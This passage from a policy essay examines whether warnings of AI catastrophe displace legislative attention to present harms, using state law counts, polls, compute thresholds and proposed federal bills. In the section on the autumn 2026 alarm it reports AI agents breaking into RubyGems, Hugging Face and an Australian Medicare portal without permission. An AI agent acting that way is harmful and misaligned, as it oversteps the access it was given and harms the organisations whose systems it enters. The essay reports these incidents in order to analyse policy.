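The closest evidence on lawmakers comes from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They randomly varied the message. Some legislators received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Some messages were about economic and geopolitical effects, and others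 were about social and ethical ones.

Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register, or attended. Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control message, so a response rate of 10% would rise to about 13%. Expert information did about as well.

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with ethical harms as with economic competition. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that stories about a geopolitical race have no built-in advantage over stories about actual injustices.

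But none of the stories described by Schiff and Schiff concerned a catastrophe, and the experiment did not make legislators choose between topics. A legislator could click on the China story and spend a minute or two on it without giving up a hearing on facial recognition. Some of the clicks may also have come from staff.

### Two worries and one calendar

Recent American polls suggest that people worry about several things at once. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Polls like these show how common each worry is, but not whether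 one has reduced another.

A committee's time is limited, so present harms can get less of it even if nobody becomes less concerned about them. Suppose a committee divides 100 hours between discrimination and catastrophe in proportion to how seriously its members rate them, and they rate discrimination at 8 and catastrophe at 5. Discrimination gets 61.5 hours. If alarming headlines raise the catastrophe rating by 0.31, the largest increase Hoes and Gilardi found on a ten-point scale for existential harm, discrimination gets 60.1 hours, although its rating has not changed.

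That is a small loss, and if the alarm also led the committee to spend 110 hours on AI, discrimination would gain time overall, getting about 66 hours. But real committees don't divide their time so smoothly. If two bills are competing for the last hearing before a deadline, a slight change in priorities could leave one of them without a hearing.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result from Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

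Lawmakers may not act on public concern even when it stays steady. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* analysed whether the way the public discussed AI influenced what federal policymakers said afterwards. Public attention led policymakers to pay more attention to AI in general, but not to its ethical implications. State legislators respond to national politicians as well as to their constituents, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), so a warning that persuades a few national leaders could change state agendas without changing public opinion.

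### How to test crowding out among lawmakers

A survey of legislators would be the easiest test, but few of them answer surveys. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states. If researchers split a sample of that size into two groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

A field experiment could reach far more people and make them choose between concerns. Researchers might send half of the 7,300 state legislators an accurate briefing on catastrophic risk, and the other half a briefing of the same length on a subject unrelated to AI. A week later, the researchers would offer every legislator one free hour of an expert's help with a single AI bill, on their choice of discrimination, children's safety, jobs or catastrophic risk. If warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, fewer legislators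 in the first group than in the second should ask for help with discrimination.

The researchers would have to count requests as a share of everyone they emailed, not as a share of all requests. Otherwise, a warning that led more people to ask about catastrophe would look like crowding out even if as many people asked about discrimination as before. If 2.5% of the comparison group asked for help with discrimination, the experiment could reliably detect a drop to about 1.5%, but probably not a smaller drop. A third group could receive a briefing on the benefits that AI companies promise, to test whether promises also displace present concerns, but the smaller groups would make the results less precise.

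Scott, Collier and colleagues, in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, ran a randomised trial of research outreach that examined how state legislators used research in public discourse. That outcome is closer to legislators' work than a click is. To test whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present concerns, researchers would ideally measure hours of hearings, staff time, amendments and the weeks of bargaining before a vote, rather than whether a legislator spends an hour with an expert.

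Members of a legislature share a calendar and talk to each other, so an experiment on those outcomes would have to assign whole states instead of individuals. Half the states could receive the briefing on catastrophe before the session and the other half after it, so that every legislature would eventually get it. With 25 states in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. If states typically spent 10 hours on discrimination by AI, with a standard deviation of 6 hours, the loss would have to be about 5 hours. Using records from earlier sessions would improve the precision. The researchers should also track bills that have nothing to do with AI, because an extra hearing on catastrophe might take time from a bill on water supplies instead of one on hiring software.

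## What lawmakers took up as expectations about AI rose

No one has run such an experiment, so the closest substitute is the record of what legislators did as expectations about AI rose. Most of that record comes from American states, which passed more than 350 AI laws between 2023 and mid-2026, while Congress passed no general AI law.

### Laws by subject

State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, counted 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025, in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

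The laws of 2023 covered subjects such as police use of AI and fake political advertisements. In 2025 nearly half of the laws (67) restricted deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video of real people. Another 22 applied only to public bodies, and 27, such as those setting up study groups, imposed no duties. The remaining 28 imposed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

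Two of those 28 laws with duties for companies were mainly about catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. These two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, made up 1.4% of the year's AI laws and were the first such state laws. Illinois passed a third in 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The figure is somewhat higher for bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) puts 2.9% of bills under frontier models and 5.4% under a separate "AI safety" category. Even if every bill in both categories were about catastrophe, the share would be only about 8%.

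The shares of bills in the table come from the Forum. The information on 2025 laws comes from MultiState, including its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and, for health care, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025).

| Subject | Share of bills, 2025 | Laws, 2025 | Laws, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes | No separate figure | 67 | No total yet |
| Health care | 8.8% | 9 by August | At least 6 on health insurers by July |
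| Chatbots | 3.8% | 5 with duties for companies | 14 on companion chatbots by July |
| Employment | 9.6% | None specific to it with duties for companies | Includes California's SB 947, signed on 30 September |
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 | 1, in Illinois |

Bills on deepfakes and chatbots were the most successful, and both technologies had identifiable victims. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) links lawmakers' interest in chatbots to court cases and reports of chatbots that allegedly encouraged young people to think about suicide. By July 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed laws that year on companion chatbots or similar products.

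Employment bills fared worst. Legislators introduced about three times as many of them as bills on frontier models, but MultiState's November 2025 list of 26 laws that impose duties on companies includes none specifically about hiring or managing workers. Crowding out might explain this, but hiring bills such as AB 1018 also attract more opponents than frontier bills because they affect far more organisations. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, which WilmerHale lists among California's new AI laws. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

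### What the counts leave out

The totals depend heavily on what each tracker includes. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 AI laws, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) counted 159. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 20 because it looked only for bills likely to create direct duties for companies. MultiState also found 301 bills on deepfakes, while *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2026) lists 64 on deepfakes and biometrics together, probably because it sorted bills into different themes.

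Counting laws also gives each one equal weight, whatever its importance. A 2025 California law that requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human being counts as much as SB 53 or Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions.

A count also can't show what nobody proposed. A legislature that passed ten laws against discrimination might have passed fifteen if its best staff had not been busy with frontier models, or it might still have passed ten, and the count would be the same either way. The total grew from 99 laws to 144, which rules out the simplest version of crowding out, in which two new frontier laws left less room for everything else. But the number of laws on any one subject could still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

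### Why the broad discrimination bills failed

Efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination did suffer a clear setback. Brennen and colleagues found that dozens of bills in 2025 would have created broad protection against it, and all failed. In 2026 Colorado cut back its own law. Laws on frontier AI advanced in the same two years, as one would expect if fear of catastrophe had displaced concern about bias.

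Yet legislators also gave up broad laws for narrow ones on privacy, cryptocurrency and children's safety online, where hardly anyone was warning of human extinction. The move to narrower laws therefore probably had a more general cause. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the shift on discrimination to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. They also think the administration's push to stop states from enforcing AI laws spurred Democratic states to act and helped produce the RAISE Act.

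### A test of displacement from 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, posted an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum in which he looked for more direct evidence of displacement. Warnings of extinction had suddenly become prominent that spring, so he could compare the periods before and after. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites his analysis. Grunewald disclosed that his own work was closer to people focused on existential risk than to those focused on present harms.

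He considered five kinds of evidence:

- new government policies
- Google searches
- Twitter followers of people who campaign about present harms
- grants to organisations that work on those harms
- whether concern about climate change had displaced other environmental causes

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Campaigners gained Twitter followers at least as fast as they had before expectations about AI rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The environmental comparison was inconclusive.

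Grunewald also found evidence for the other side in the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. He gave this evidence less weight because an international summit has good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

Grunewald used a statistical model of the search data to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14 topics, he found no effect distinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype. It was also associated with fewer searches for copyright (0.3 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk) and slightly fewer for "AI ethics". Grunewald mentioned copyright as a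 possible exception but did not mention the result for AI ethics. He also assumed that no outside event affected two of these topics at once, which he admitted was unrealistic.

He concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far. The evidence supports that modest claim for 2023. But foundations can take a year to change direction, and none of his indicators measured hearings or legislative staff time. His best policy evidence was the executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

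### Washington bets on the promise

Optimism about AI is easier to see in officials' discussions than in the laws states enacted. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that state AI committees discussed risks in far less depth than benefits in every sector.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that AI could bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and that the United States had to win the AI race. This combines the promise with the urgency that Joly found in earlier technologies. The plan recommended more than 90 actions, many of them to remove rules or build data centres faster.

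The plan also recommended government tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. An optimistic plan kept some work on catastrophic risk while reducing attention to present harms. The evidence of bias in software had not weakened by 2025, so the removal is a more plausible example of expectations distorting priorities than SB 53. But hostility to diversity programmes explains the removal at least as well as hype about AI does.

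The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A framework for a federal law to override state AI laws followed in March 2026. Two attempts in Congress had already failed by then, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

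These threats may have had some effect. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. But Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and some other states hold shorter ones. Brennen also found no clear sign that the threat to broadband money decided which states held back. The states that had passed laws had less broadband money at stake on average, but by his figures that would reverse once California acted. The December order said that the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data centres, and both subjects were popular in 2026, though they probably would have been anyway.

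On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence". He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He also rejected international supervision and compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). But Nordmann uses climate change as an example of an alarming forecast with good evidence behind it, so the comparison weakens Trump's argument.

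Critics of catastrophic framing often say that warnings advertise AI's power. Trump's speech advertised that power without giving a warning. But a new name alone doesn't change a regulatory priority, and his administration had acted more cautiously than he spoke. By July it had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

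Trump was speaking during a political alarm that began when Coxon left Anthropic and said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who stayed at the company, publicly supported Coxon.

News of actual incidents came out in the same weeks. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, list several. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. In September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, their public health insurance system, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called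 the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the AI industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public, citing safety. Even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined Senator Bernie Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI race (Oliphant, 2026, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*).

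The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can enter other organisations' systems without permission and that developers did not always prevent it, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. Suppose that people who expect a catastrophe would have put the chance of such break-ins by now at 90%, and people who expect only ordinary security problems would have put it at 60%. The break-ins would then favour the catastrophic view by a factor of 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of catastrophe to about 14%. A legislator can therefore be sure that agents need better controls and still be very unsure about Coxon's forecast.

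### Republican doubts about the warnings

Several Republicans in the House of Representatives distrusted the companies' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing of Montana, who saw "a false sense of urgency" and pointed out that worried executives could stop the work in their own companies. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of using government to suppress competition. Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "HOAX".

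A reasonable answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, so an executive could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But an executive who wanted to avoid competing would say the same thing. Amodei proposed that the largest companies coordinate their approach, which Wimbish and Dayen see as the beginnings of a cartel. They suggest that the companies' real reason to slow down could be their heavy spending.

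The Illinois law is a small test of Knott's suspicion. OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But the audits the law requires from 2028 apply to certain large frontier developers, so the direct cost falls on companies like OpenAI and not on small rivals. OpenAI could still gain, since it hoped a few large states would in effect set one national standard.

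Other Republicans wanted action. Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House's AI task force, cited recent "warning shots" and feared a "Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler of New York introduced a bill with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer that would require NIST to write standards for AI agents. The standards would let organisations identify every agent on their networks, check where it came from, watch what it does and cut off its access.

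### Would existing law be enough?

Wimbish and Dayen ask why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. Much of existing law does apply to AI. Utah has made clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and a 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Competition law already limits what rival companies may agree to with each other. Using these laws would also avoid the risk of writing new ones during a panic.

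The agents' break-ins are a harder case. Federal computer crime law mostly punishes people who gain access intentionally or knowingly, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove either if nobody at the company told the agent to break in. The victim can sue for negligence, but only after discovering the intrusion, and Australia's government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. Many states considered bills in 2026 on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that none had passed by mid-year.

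Existing law also acts mainly after harm has occurred. That is often adequate for a biased hiring tool, since a court can award damages and order the employer to stop. It is little use against a harm too large for the company ever to pay for. Whether existing law is enough therefore depends partly on how likely such a harm is, and people disagree about that forecast.

### Rules for events and rules for forecasts

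By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
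| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

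These proposals respond partly to events and partly to forecasts. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face and Medicare. Its power to limit the growth of capabilities is based on a forecast that growth could become too fast to control. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement responds to both events and forecasts. The break-ins showed that developers' own checks can fail, but the case for blocking a release in advance depends on how bad the next failure might be. Lawler and Gottheimer's bill responds almost entirely to events and would be useful even if AI made no further progress.

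The state laws on frontier models rest mostly on forecasts, requiring developers to plan for catastrophes that have not occurred. They also require developers to report incidents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the deadline is 72 hours in New York and, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours in California.

California's SB 53 shows how forecasts about AI can narrow a duty to report actual incidents. The law defines a reportable incident largely in terms of death, bodily injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent entered a health insurance portal and did little damage, the incident would probably not meet that definition, although a regulator trying to judge the risk of losing control of AI would want to know about it.

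## How AI rules fared when capabilities disappointed or surprised

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations also rests on a forecast about which models will matter. Three events since the start of 2025 have tested such forecasts. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a strong model with far less computation than many Western officials had thought necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of its publicity. In 2026, AI models improved much faster than in previous years.

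### DeepSeek and the price of a strong model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors began to doubt that good AI needed so many chips.

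DeepSeek had published enough detail to estimate the training computation. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which applies 37 billion parameters to each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, and later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000.

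CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, American models released in 2023 and 2024, at around 10^25 operations. R1 was better at mathematics than either. The AI Act's threshold therefore put a weaker model in a stricter category than a stronger one. This mismatch arose more than six months before the rules for such models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The rules that followed mostly concerned DeepSeek's nationality and data handling. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, and Texas banned it from state devices. California's legislators adopted the 10^26 compute threshold eight months after DeepSeek released R1.

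People used DeepSeek to argue both for and against export controls on chips. Opponents said the controls had failed, since the company had succeeded despite them. Supporters answered that it would have done more with better chips, and CSIS agreed that China still lacked the computing power to run advanced models widely. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In July it reversed the decision. DeepSeek's abilities had not changed in those three months, so trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying probably explain the reversal better.

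### What the disappointment over GPT-5 changed

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users were unimpressed. The software meant to send hard questions to a stronger version of the model malfunctioned on the first day, and people complained so much about losing the older GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back.

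Some officials drew broad conclusions from this. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar scores, whereas believers in a rapid take-off had expected one company to pull far ahead. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

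GPT-5 fell short of its publicity but roughly kept to the trend set by earlier models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. At that pace it doubles roughly every six and a half months, close to the seven-month average that METR had found for the previous six years.

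The sceptics had a point about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. In Anthropic figures reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o3 scored 149, a gain that anyone judging progress by pretraining alone would have missed.

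A single weak launch is also limited evidence about where a technology is going. Suppose people who expected rapid progress would have given a 40% chance of such a disappointment in 2025, and sceptics an 80% chance. The launch would then double the odds in the sceptics' favour. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should still have given rapid progress a one in three chance.

Few rules, if any, seem to have changed because of GPT-5. In December 2025 Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Both decisions fit the view that fears of advanced AI were overblown, but the policy behind them predated GPT-5's launch. In July the administration had published its plan to remove AI rules and agreed to allow H20 sales to China, and Congress had considered blocking state laws even earlier. Disappointment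 with GPT-5 made the existing policy easier to defend, but it did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53 in California seven weeks after the launch.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

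That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Either result would have astonished most people in March. But if a law had applied to models that scored above 75%, it would have covered Claude on the standard setup but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which had solved everything on the adapted one.

Other measures also show a speed-up, though its size varies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict a fixed set of text. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten times and adds that progress on tests of ability did not speed up nearly as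 much.

By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more cautious reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024. On this reading, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the industry speeding up fourfold. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

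If AI progress runs at even twice the expected pace, a law reviewed every two years would face four years' worth of expected change between reviews. Regulators may also struggle to notice the faster pace, because the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The public models are also not the best ones. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

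The White House changed course before any legislature did. An executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review covered the models most capable of cyberattacks and gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). On 29 September the administration added an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

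### What each law counts, and who can change it

The compute thresholds look alike, but they differ in which operations count towards the total and in who can move the line.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Who can change the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used to train the model | Commerce Department |
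| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Training; fine-tuning such a model with 3 × 10^25 more also created a covered model | A new state body, from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All of these, plus generating synthetic training data | European Commission |

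The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 shows that the bill's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, since they fixed it only until the end of 2026. An early version of SB 53 had a similar safeguard. According to the California Assembly, it authorised the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer so that the bill would keep up with technology. By September 2025 legislators had removed that power, dropped independent audits, and raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly lists the removal of the attorney general's power among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

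A yearly review by California's Department of Technology remains, but the department can only recommend new definitions, as the National Law Review explains. The legislature has to pass another law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Legislators seem to have known that the threshold might fail. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 mentions possible future risks from smaller systems and suggests that later safety laws should not depend on computing power alone.

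The European Commission has more freedom because it can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. The Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. The Commission can also place a single model in the stricter category if the model is as capable as those above the threshold, so it could have designated DeepSeek's R1 without changing the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the stricter category.

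The EU's wider counting rule can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a company spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training and another 4 × 10^24 on having an older model write practice problems for the new one, the EU total is 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the new model over the threshold. Under California's wording, the practice problems probably don't count, because they are written before training starts. The gap between the two totals will grow as developers rely more on synthetic data.

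### Why most new Claude models miss California's line

When SB 53 passed, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations seemed likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027. Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, but that "future models will be much bigger" (Willison, 2025).

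Training runs grew less than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is in a position to know, but the company is also campaigning for a different rule.

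"Most" means that SB 53's threshold covers fewer than half of the year's Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from a colleague of Kaplan's that the compute total already includes reinforcement learning, so California's counting rule doesn't bring the rest over the threshold.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, because the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above the line and that several of the Opus models are below it. If he is right, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework, and its employees have the law's whistleblower protections. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model covers only models above the line, so Anthropic could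 release a strong Opus model below the line without one. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the law matters more for developers that would rather not.

The larger gap would open if a company never crossed the compute threshold. Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run, 机器之心 reports. California's SB 53 would then impose no duties on that company, however capable its models became, even for models it used only internally. The law requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, which is one of the few ways a government could learn about an unreleased model. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold.

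The EU's threshold works better for now. Its stricter category covers every model that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and California's covers none of them. Kaplan's disclosure does not show how many Claude models used fewer than 10^25 operations.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need a lot of it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and serve customers. Regulators could therefore learn something from a company's total computing power, even if the size of one training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do.

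### The arithmetic of a falling requirement

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

The time until the requirement falls below the EU's line is the time it takes efficiency to rise tenfold. That is log 10 ÷ log 6, or 1.29 years, which is about fifteen months. The answer depends on the rate:

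| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Months until the EU line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 |

The sixfold figure could be too high or too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements work best in large training runs. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A small laboratory trying to reproduce today's frontier with less computation may therefore gain less than the average suggests. The figure could instead be too low because researchers often infer efficiency by comparing a model's ability with an outside estimate of its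 computation. If those estimates have become increasingly inflated, a possibility Kaplan's disclosure raises, true efficiency has risen faster than they thought. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the rate.

The calculation applies to a fixed level of ability. Frontier models could stay above both thresholds, because companies also spend more on computation each year. If lawmakers want to know what the leading companies are building, a threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs is adequate. But if they are worried that a model could help someone make a weapon, the danger comes with a certain level of ability. A model that reaches that level with fewer operations next year will be just as dangerous, unless defences have improved enough to reduce the danger.

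A regulator would have to lower a threshold by about 14% every month to hold it at a constant level of ability. If the regulator reviewed it once a year, the threshold would be up to six times too high before it was corrected. Even the Commission's faster procedure would lag, because efficiency would rise by a factor of about two and a half if Parliament or the Council took the full six months to consider a new number.

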